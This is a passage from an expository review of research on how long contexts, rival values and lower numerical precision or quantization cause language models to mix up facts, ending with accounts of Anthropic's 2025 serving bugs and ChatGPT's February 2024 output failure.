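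In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each problem into its evidence and its question and put filler between them. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, short programs, and adding up three variables from a list of 50. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word, to check that it could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

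They then made the filler less distracting. When they used blank spaces instead of essays, accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by at least 7% on every task. It also fell, by up to 20% for Llama, when the spaces came first and the evidence stood right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it at all. The model then saw only the evidence and the question, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between them. Accuracy fell even so, as this table shows in percent and percentage points:

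| Task | Llama, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change with 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Short programs | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) studied retrieval alone. Each prompt contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu surrounded the statement with either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored between 96 and 100% at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements in the same places, it scored between 11 and 21%.

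The same study also gives a reason to doubt the masking test. When Liu masked the neutral filler, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 percentage points. The filler did no harm when it was visible, so the mask itself must have caused the drop. The likely reason is that the masked tokens still take up positions, so the model has to process two pieces of text separated by a huge gap, which never happens in training.

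Spaces were also a poor choice of filler. The same Qwen model scored 59.1% on exam questions without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with spaces. Thousands of spaces in a row are probably as unusual an input for a model as a gap in its positions.

These results undermine the tests with masks and spaces, but not the one with essays. The essays were ordinary visible text with little in common with the exam questions, and Llama's accuracy still fell. Liu did not test exam questions with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and acknowledges that length may hurt reasoning.

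The two studies had largely similar results on retrieval. Llama could still recite a problem after 30,000 tokens of essays, and Qwen could still find a code after 32,000 tokens of neutral filler.

A model that can recite a text may still be unable to look up a particular part of it. Once recitation has started, each word leads to the next, a pattern that induction heads handle well. To add up three variables, the model has to pick three lines out of 50 that look almost the same. That task showed some of the largest drops. The 47 irrelevant variables were part of the evidence, so neither the spaces nor the mask removed them. Some of the failures that Du and colleagues attribute to length may therefore be lookup failures that the recitation test didn't detect.

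### When the rival is about the same item

Liu also recorded the attention the model gave to the evidence just before answering, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. Across 126,473 trials on five models, this attention explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much the right answer's log-probability fell, while context length explained 2 to 8%.

The comparison is somewhat biased against finding an effect of length, because the main analysis covered only contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. An analysis of two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens gave a similar contrast, but length again varied only fourfold. Liu also did not test whether changing the attention would change the answers, so a common cause could explain the correlation.

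Most of the damage came from statements that gave the queried item a different value, such as a second code for the river. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored between 97 and 100% if there was no such rival and between 25 and 52% if there was at least one. The average loss in log-probability for Qwen2.5 1.5B rose with the number of rivals:

| Rivals in a 2,048-token context | Measured loss | Loss if the model split its probability evenly |
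|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The last column, which is not part of the study, shows a weakness in the test. If a prompt gives the river two codes and the question doesn't specify which one counts, even a perfect reader can only guess. A reader that gives the intended value and its $k$ rivals equal probability has a loss of $\ln(k+1)$. The model's loss was about twice that, so it did worse than such a reader, but much of the loss was unavoidable. At 32,000 tokens, the average prompt contained about 50 rivals, so no model could have scored well.

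Statements about other items did little harm, even though only they could cause a mix-up in the strict sense. This finding covers only short contexts, because every prompt of 4,000 tokens or more happened to contain at least one rival. The retrieval tests also used a single artificial task and models with at most 3 billion weights.

### Old values that won't go away

A fairer test gives the model a rule for choosing between competing values. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) used prompts that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", in mixed order. The model then had to give the last value for every category, as a doctor might ask for a patient's latest blood pressure.

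Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. This resembles the law for overshadowing, although here the competing values are in the prompt instead of the weights. When the model made a mistake after a few updates, it usually gave a value from just before the last one. With more updates, it gave values from further back, and eventually values that were not in the list, or no value at all. Telling the model to ignore the earlier values helped very little.

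More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran another experiment that kept the length fixed. Each prompt contained all 46 categories, with either 125 or 350 updates per category, and they varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right when it had to report two categories and less than 5% right when it had to report all 46. Neither the prompt's length nor the number of old values in it changed, so neither can explain that drop. The experiment instead shows a limit on how many lookups the model can manage in one answer.

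Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended the test to 39 models and asked about either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and only 3% of the latest ones. The researchers also sorted the errors, using some additional models:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
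|---|---|---|
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value not in the prompt | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The models hardly ever gave a landform as the current kind of visual art. This is partly because a landform obviously doesn't fit, whereas Joe could love pie as easily as jam. Even so, the models kept to the right category and lost track of the order of its values, rather than mixing fragments from different parts of the prompt as the lossy-database picture would suggest.

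Wang and Sun considered this weakness inherent in the transformer, but the differences between models make that doubtful. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all six levels into a score with a maximum of about 188. For the latest value, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and OpenAI's o1 scored 22, although o1 tied for the best score on first values. Larger models did better in Wang and Sun's study, but in Chattaraj and Raj's, size didn't significantly predict accuracy on the latest value.

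### Weak matches and a million tokens

The questions in Liu's test repeated the wording of the evidence, so the right tokens probably scored far above the filler. People often phrase a question differently from the text that answers it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a retrieval software company, tested 18 models while varying this similarity. The researchers wrote eight answers to each question, such as one about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and some answers were closer to the question's wording and meaning than others. They hid one answer in a long text and asked the model the question. In short contexts, the better models could answer even when the match was weak. As the context grew, accuracy fell faster on weak matches than on close ones.

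The arithmetic of the softmax may explain this. Suppose that, in separate tests, a close match scores 10 above the filler and a weak match scores 7 above it. With 100 tokens of filler, the close match gets 99.5% of the attention and the weak match gets 92%, so both are easy to find. With 10,000 tokens, the shares fall to 69% and 10%. Neutral filler can therefore be harmless in one test and harmful in another, depending on how well the question matches the evidence.

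Chroma also added distractors, sentences that almost answered the question. The correct sentence contained the best writing tip from a college classmate, while the distractors contained a tip from a professor or the classmate's worst tip. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with context length. The right answer was clear in this test, unlike in the one with two codes for the river. A model that gives the professor's tip has attributed one person's advice to another, and longer contexts did make this kind of mix-up more likely. Claude models more often replied that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

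Dilution becomes much easier to see near a million tokens. Gollapudi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to read a collection of documents and write the four-digit code of the one that answered a query. In training, it saw 256 documents at a time. In the largest tests, it saw 10,000, or about a million tokens, many of them chosen because they resembled a right answer. The table gives the share of correct codes, in percent, for web searches and for questions that require combining facts:

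| Method | Web searches, 500 documents | Web searches, 10,000 documents | Combined facts, 500 documents | Combined facts, 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Same model, keeping only its 256 best matches | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Separate search model | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

The search model is a useful comparison because it encodes each document separately, so additional documents can't dilute anything. Its accuracy on web searches still dropped to 20.2%, which must be due to the growing number of wrong documents that match almost as well as the right one. On the other task, the search model kept most of its accuracy while the language model lost nearly all of its own, so most of the language model's drop on that task comes from how it handles a long context. Keeping only the 256 best-matching documents from the middle layers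 onward almost closed the gap, which fits the dilution explanation well.

In one important layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. The total output shrank by only 36%, so the contributions from other documents did not cancel out as random vectors would. At least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 51% of queries at 2,500 documents, but for only 8% at 10,000. The model was also working with 40 times as many documents as in training, so a model trained on longer contexts might do better.

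Gollapudi and colleagues also gave the web-search test to Gemini 3 Flash, without any special training. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, not far below the search model's 20.2%, so close rivals may account for most of the fall.

### From "lost in the middle" to current models

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models often overlooked facts in the middle of a long prompt, an effect called "lost in the middle". In 2024, the RULER benchmark showed that models could use far less text than their advertised context windows suggested. Both results describe old models, but Chroma tried 11 positions in its retrieval test and found no notable differences between them. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the document appeared in its context, even when the context was nearly full.

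Developers now use harder tests with several near-identical items. In MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, a long conversation contains similar requests, such as several for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, say the third. The version with eight such items is closer to a test of mix-ups than a search for one odd sentence, because the model has to tell the items apart by their order. These scores, in percent, come from 2026:

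| Model | At a shorter length | Near 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8 (128,000 tokens) | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3 |

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude come from the article *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026). The others come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Small differences between companies mean little, because Google tested at exactly 1 million tokens while OpenAI averaged results over lengths from 512,000 tokens upward, and each used its own version of the test. OpenAI also reports its best result across all levels of reasoning effort.

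Comparisons within one company are safer. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score drops by almost 38 points between 128,000 and 1 million tokens, so long contexts still cause many errors in some current models. But OpenAI's models improved from 36.6% to 96.3% in the six months to September. Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts.

OpenAI doesn't explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra may have wider gaps between its attention scores, a different form of attention or more training on long texts, or it may use its reasoning to check the order of the requests. Its score shows that a million tokens and seven similar alternatives don't inevitably cause a mix-up. But Chattaraj and Raj's largest test had far more competing values, 299 per category, so the score doesn't guarantee that the model could accurately track a long, frequently changing record.

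For retrieval, claim (c) is true only under certain conditions. Longer prompts cause more mix-ups when they add close rivals to the correct answer, when the question only weakly matches the evidence, or when the context is much longer than those the model trained on. If none of these applies, tens of thousands of extra tokens may make no difference. Someone who wants to avoid mix-ups should therefore delete outdated drafts and superseded figures from a prompt before worrying about its length.

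### Finding a fact and using it

The evidence that length itself lowers accuracy is stronger for reasoning, at least in smaller models. Even if we discount the tests with masks and spaces, accuracy still fell when the filler was ordinary essays. A simple remedy that shortens the context also points to length as a cause. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B copy out the relevant evidence from the long prompt, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached without filler. The model could find the evidence and do the mathematics separately, but it did much worse when it had to do both in one long context.

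The drop may occur because reasoning requires many lookups. A model that writes out a solution has to look back at the problem at nearly every step, and if each of 20 lookups succeeds 99% of the time, all 20 succeed only 82% of the time. Nobody has shown that this causes the drop, and it is a weaker explanation for tasks like adding three variables, which take only a few lookups.

Commercial models of that period did better. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. A Claude model, however, fell 67.6 points to 14.6% on the exam questions. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude must often have failed to choose an option. The published results also list the same figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error,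 so its results are weak evidence either way.

None of this establishes that the additional reasoning errors are mix-ups, because Du and colleagues counted right and wrong answers without sorting the wrong ones by type. In the one error they print in full, the problem sets $x_1$ to 100, $x_2$ to $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $x_2+46$, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model correctly worked out that $x_2$ equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of $x_2$ and could not solve the problem. It did not substitute a different value for the one it had lost.

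## What does lower numerical precision do to the answers?

Overlapping keys and attention spread across long contexts would cause errors even on a computer that never rounded a number. According to claim (d), rounding makes the problem worse.

Lower precision can introduce errors in three ways. Software can round a model's stored weights to save memory, which changes the model. The processor also rounds intermediate results every time the model runs. Finally, code that converts numbers between formats can contain bugs, which can do far more harm than rounding.

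### How computers round

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains it with decimal numbers limited to three digits. The number 1,230 becomes 1.23 × 10³, and 23.4 becomes 2.34 × 10¹. Their exact sum is 1,253.4, but the computer has to store it as 1,250.

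Real formats do this in binary. One bit gives the sign. Several give the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and the rest give the fraction, which sets its precision. With $m$ fraction bits, neighboring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-m}$ apart.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbors from 16 to 32 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000019 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
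| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0156 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |

Developers like bf16 because it covers the same range as fp32 in half the space, but it has only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, its values are 0.125 apart. If two candidate tokens have logits of 20.05 and 19.97, both round to 20, and the program has to break the tie by some fixed rule, such as taking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. In fp16 the logits become 20.047 and 19.969, so the first token still ranks higher.

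Most decisions are not that close. In the example about Ana and Ben, "Norway" had a logit of 9 and "Peru" had 6. Neighboring bf16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so the gap of 3 was 48 times that spacing.

### Four weights in 4 bits

Quantization usually uses fewer bits than these 16-bit formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale. A simple method chooses the scale so that the group's largest weight becomes the largest integer. It then divides every weight by the scale and stores the nearest integer. To use a weight, the software multiplies the integer by the scale.

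For example, if the table that stored two facts without crosstalk has the values $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, its four weights are 1, −0.75, 0 and 1.25. With integers from −7 to 7, the scale is 1.25/7, or about 0.179. With 8 bits and integers from −127 to 127, the scale is about 0.0098.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Weight after 4-bit storage | 8-bit integer | Weight after 8-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
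| 1 | 6 | 1.071 | 102 | 1.004 |
| −0.75 | −4 | −0.714 | −76 | −0.748 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 7 | 1.25 | 127 | 1.25 |

The original table returned exactly $v_2$ for the key $(0.6,\,0.8)$, because the contributions $0.6\times 1$ and $0.8\times(-0.75)$ cancelled. With 4-bit storage they no longer cancel, and the table returns $v_2+0.07\,v_1$. With 8-bit storage it returns $v_2+0.004\,v_1$. Coarser weights therefore bring back crosstalk, as claim (d) predicts.

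In this example the crosstalk is harmless, since the right answer still scores 14 times as high as the wrong one. In a table filled with as many facts as it can hold, the right answers would lead by much less, and the same rounding could put some wrong answers ahead.

One unusually large weight can also make rounding less accurate for the rest of its group. If this group contained a fifth weight of 5, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.71, and every other weight would be rounded to a multiple of that. Real systems limit this problem by using groups of, say, 64 or 128 weights. Some also use methods such as GPTQ, which compensates for the errors from rounding some weights by adjusting those it has not yet rounded.

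### How many facts survive?

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to lower the numerical precision of models they had trained on invented biographies. Storing each weight in 8 bits had a negligible effect on the number of facts the models held, even when they were filled to their limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. Storing each weight in 4 bits cut their capacity by more than half.

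The 4-bit format has enough room, since these models had stored only two bits per weight. The problem is more likely that training had spread the facts over small differences between weights, which the rounding then erased. If so, a model trained with rounded weights from the start should do better.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this on the same kind of biographies. During this training, the software keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses the rounded version to make predictions. It applies every correction to the precise copy, so small corrections can add up until the weight moves to the next rounded value. The other weights can adapt to the errors that remain. The table shows how many bits of fact per weight models with about 27 million weights could store. The 16-bit version stored 1.72 bits per weight.

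| When the rounding happened | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 1.67–1.71 | 0.12–0.17 |
| During training | 1.59–1.68 | 1.00–1.23 |

Researchers tried four ways of rounding a finished model to 4 bits, and none preserved more than a tenth of its capacity. Training in 4 bits preserved 58 to 71% of that capacity. The 71% came from keeping the learning rate (the size of each correction) at its peak until the last tenth of training.

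The capacity lost after training is far greater than Allen-Zhu and Li found. Paudel and Sheshappanavar deliberately gave their models more facts than the models could hold, so there was no spare capacity to absorb errors. They also calculated capacity from prediction error, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. An ordinary model that isn't full would probably lose less.

Their results at even lower precision show that different measures of the damage can disagree widely. In models whose main weights could take only three values, the capacity first rose during training and then collapsed to 9% of the 16-bit level. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, barely reflected the collapse, at only 1.6 times the 16-bit level. The collapse began with the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The weights behind the scores for month names grew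 out of control during training. When the researchers made the month predictable from the person's first name, the collapse disappeared. Since the collapsed models' other predictions hardly changed, Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models had actually lost.

These experiments suggest that the large loss at 4 bits comes from rounding a finished model. Developers can avoid much of it by training the model for 4-bit use. Test results for a model quantized after training are therefore a poor guide to how well a model trained for 4-bit storage works. But the largest model in these experiments had about 47 million weights, and a model like GLM-5 has more than 15,000 times as many, so the percentages may be different for models that large.

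### Facts and package names in real models

The losses look milder in models that people use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, quantized Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B after training and tested their recall of facts. The models recalled about as many facts at 8 bits as before, but at 4 bits their accuracy fell under every quantization method, and it fell more in the smaller Qwen model. Accuracy tended to fall most on the kinds of facts that the original model recalled poorly.

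They also scored individual neurons by how much each raised the probability of the right answer. In Qwen2.5 7B, quantization weakened these contributions mainly in the last two layers. In Llama 3 8B, it weakened them in somewhat earlier layers, while the contributions of the final layers grew.

A second test used questions that combine two facts, like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Quantization lowered accuracy on the first fact by up to 30%, and on the second by 4% on average. We can't tell from these figures which step is more fragile, because one is a maximum and the other an average. The average loss for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.77%, and some quantized models improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that the noise added by quantization may occasionally help, but they did not test this.

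In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen models for commands to install packages, which are pieces of published code, for the programming language Go, and checked whether each package's web address existed. An invented name is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to run the command.

On a set of basic programming exercises, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, invented 53.6% of the packages it named at full precision and 98.8% at 4 bits. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, 8-bit storage raised its rate of invented packages only from 40.6% to 43.0%.

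But the effect was not consistent. On the Stack Overflow questions, the 7-billion-weight model's rate of invented packages fell from 34.0% at full precision to 10.2% at 4 bits. Haque and colleagues call this a surprising exception but still conclude that quantization consistently increases invented packages. Such a large drop deserves more investigation because it could come from the model suggesting different kinds of packages or from a problem in the test.

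The invented names mostly looked like real addresses on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Some could be blends that put a real author's name in front of someone else's project. Others were malformed, which suggests the model had trouble writing any valid address. The study did not trace which real names the invented ones came from, so it is evidence that severe rounding makes a very small model less reliable, but not that the additional errors are blends.

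### The same score with different answers

Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays almost the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals, question by question. An answer flipped if it went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the rest of the calculation in 16, caused almost no flips.

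Lower precision improves nearly as many answers as it makes worse because a model's wrong answers have a narrower lead over the next option, so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. In Llama 2 70B, the chosen option led the next one by an average of 76 percentage points when it was right and 43 points when it was wrong. Without this difference, a random disturbance should do more harm than good, since a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones.

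One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Suppose the model had originally answered 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 33 right answers would become wrong. About 46 wrong answers would change, and if 40% of those changed to the right option, about 18 would become right. Accuracy would fall by only about 1.4 points, although about 51 answers would have switched between right and wrong.

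Flips were rarer on easy questions and in larger models. On trivia questions, 2 to 4% of answers flipped, compared with 12 to 30% on school mathematics, where the model must write out several steps. Dutta and colleagues also had models hold short conversations, judged by GPT-4, and the models with many flips gave clearly worse answers. A long answer contains hundreds of tokens that a disturbance could change, whereas a multiple-choice test often depends on a single token. However, these were Llama 2 and Yi models from 2023, and the judge was also a model.

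Some flips are unrelated to quantization, since restarting the model or processing the questions in different groups can change answers even though the weights stay the same. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a newer approach that first counts how many answers change when someone restarts the model, regroups the questions or switches to different serving software. Only flips beyond that number count as an effect of quantization.

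### Why can the same question get different answers?

A model computes each number by adding up many others, and because of rounding, the result depends on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Between 1 and 2, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. If it starts with 1 + 0.0016, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds to 1 again, so neither small number affects the sum. In fp32, both orders give the same sum.

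Thinking Machines Lab shows that, in ordinary use of a language model, the order of addition does not depend on which of a graphics processor's cores finishes first, although this is a common explanation for why the order can change from one request to the next. When the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

The order changes because of other people's requests:

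1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together as a batch.
2. If the batch is large, there is enough work for every core, and each core can add up a whole sum by itself.
3. If the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a long sum into parts, gives them to different cores and combines the results.
4. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

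A user who sends the same question twice can therefore get a different answer the second time if the server is busier. The difference comes only from the size of the batch, and nothing from other users' messages leaks into the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ran through Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

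Both are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. The rounding swapped one answer for another that the model scored almost as highly.

The company also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new software took 42 seconds instead of 26, and most of the extra time came from parts the company had not yet optimized. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, added the method.

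### How often do answers diverge?

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on twelve setups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes. They used greedy decoding throughout. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's answers differed between setups for nearly every problem in bf16, 86% of problems in fp16, and between 2 and 6% in fp32 (the paper contains both figures).

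One published example shows how this happens. In one run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another, the two were practically tied at about 46.65%, with "have" just ahead. The percentages in the first run correspond to logits 0.125 apart, which is exactly the gap between adjacent bf16 values from 16 to 32, so a single step of rounding was enough to remove the lead.

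Once one token differs, the rest of the text can change too. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write thousands of tokens and often have two candidate tokens with nearly equal probabilities. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's accuracy across the twelve setups was 9.15 percentage points in bf16 and zero in fp32.

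Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the variation amounts to fewer than three problems. On the set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point in bf16 and no smaller in fp16, although fp16 is more precise.

In a later study, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware fixed and changed only the number format, running the same models once in bf16 and once in fp16. Between 49 and 100% of the prompts produced different texts, depending on the model and the task. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the answers to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems diverged. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens had exactly the same logit in bf16 at the point where the texts split.

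The researchers then looked for the source of the differences. Rounding errors built up through the layers in every prompt, by about the same amount whether or not the answers diverged. What set the diverging prompts apart was how close the two leading tokens were. If token $a$ leads token $b$, switching formats puts $b$ ahead of $a$ only if

$$\Delta z_b-\Delta z_a>z_a-z_b ,$$

where $z$ is a token's logit in the original format and $\Delta z$ is how much the switch changes it. In TinyLlama, the typical change was about 0.026. The lead of 3 that "Norway" had over "Peru" is more than a hundred times that.

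This suggested recalculating the final logits in fp32 only when the two leading tokens were less than 0.001 apart. The software did this for about 1% of tokens, and the share of identical answers rose from 41% to 63%. Recalculating the logits for every token was slower and slightly less effective, because it also changed decisions the two formats had already agreed on. The selective method stopped helping when the server processed eight or more requests at once, so it wouldn't make a busy commercial service's answers repeatable.

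### Different or worse?

Two answers can differ because one of them is wrong, or because there are several ways to say the same thing. Du and colleagues compared the texts and also what they achieved:

| Model and task | Identical texts | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, school mathematics | 41% | 58% gave the same final number |
| Qwen2.5 3B, school mathematics | 18% | 81% were both right or both wrong |
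| Qwen2.5 3B, short programs | 26% | 98% both passed or both failed the tests |

Outcomes changed much less often than wording, especially for programs, and the changes favored neither number format. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B got 9 right only in bf16 and 10 right only in fp16, for totals of 27% and 28%. With only 100 problems, the test could have missed a true difference of several percentage points. The model did badly partly because the researchers left out the chat format it was trained with. When they used the proper chat format for Llama 3.2 3B, it got 66% right, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

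Digits were eight times as common among the tokens that changed at lower precision as among tokens in general. This is a concern because a changed digit is more likely to make an answer wrong than a change in wording, such as "the" in place of "that".

The results still suggest that rounding during the calculation acts mostly like a coin toss between tokens the model rates about equally. It can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it is about as likely to do the reverse, and it can't by itself make the model pick an unlikely token. The variation in accuracy that Yuan and colleagues report between setups is not evidence that bf16 lowers accuracy on average. Ordinary sampling introduces far more randomness, since it sometimes picks "Peru" even when another token is so much more probable that rounding could not change which ranks first.

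For most users, bf16 is a poor explanation for a mixed-up answer. It matters more to researchers, who may mistake a lucky setup for a better model. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several sampled runs, or using fp32 if reporting a single greedy run. They also offer a compromise that stores weights in bf16 but calculates in fp32, which needs 34% less memory than using fp32 for everything.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

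Serving software can fail in ways that go well beyond rounding. The stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers came from one of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own software, and the faults affected some chips more than others.

The earliest fault, which did not involve number formats, began on 5 August. It sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

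The misconfiguration that produced the stray characters dates from 25 August. It involved an optimization meant to speed up servers that use Google's TPU chips, and it also put obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic does not attribute the error to rounding, so there is no evidence that it was a precision error.

The history of the third fault includes a precision error. Claude's software calculated the probabilities of the next token in bf16, but TPUs work natively in fp32. The compiler, which translates the code for the chip, left some steps in fp32 to save time. The most probable token could then differ from one step to another, and it sometimes dropped out of the list of candidates.

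Suppose, for example, that the best token has a logit of 20.07, which bf16 rounds to 20.125. If one step records 20.125 as the top score and a later step searches for a token with an fp32 score at least that high, it will miss the best token, whose fp32 score is still 20.07. In the example about Ana and Ben, losing "Norway" this way would leave "Peru" as the best remaining candidate. The user would see what looks like a mix-up between two people, although the model had looked up everything correctly.

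In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token occasionally went missing when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote this part of the code. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding another bug.

That other bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary. At worst, the shortcut should have made small mistakes among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The error was in the compiled program, and more precise numbers alone would not necessarily have fixed it. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a small loss of speed.

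The bug was hard to catch because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests to between 26 August and 5 September. It later added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final result may not detect a wrong token along the way. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users saw the problem.

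### ChatGPT's nonsense of February 2024

ChatGPT had a more visible failure on 20 February 2024, when it began writing strings of words that made no sense. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug into the step that chooses the numbers that represent tokens. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers", which mapped to the wrong words.

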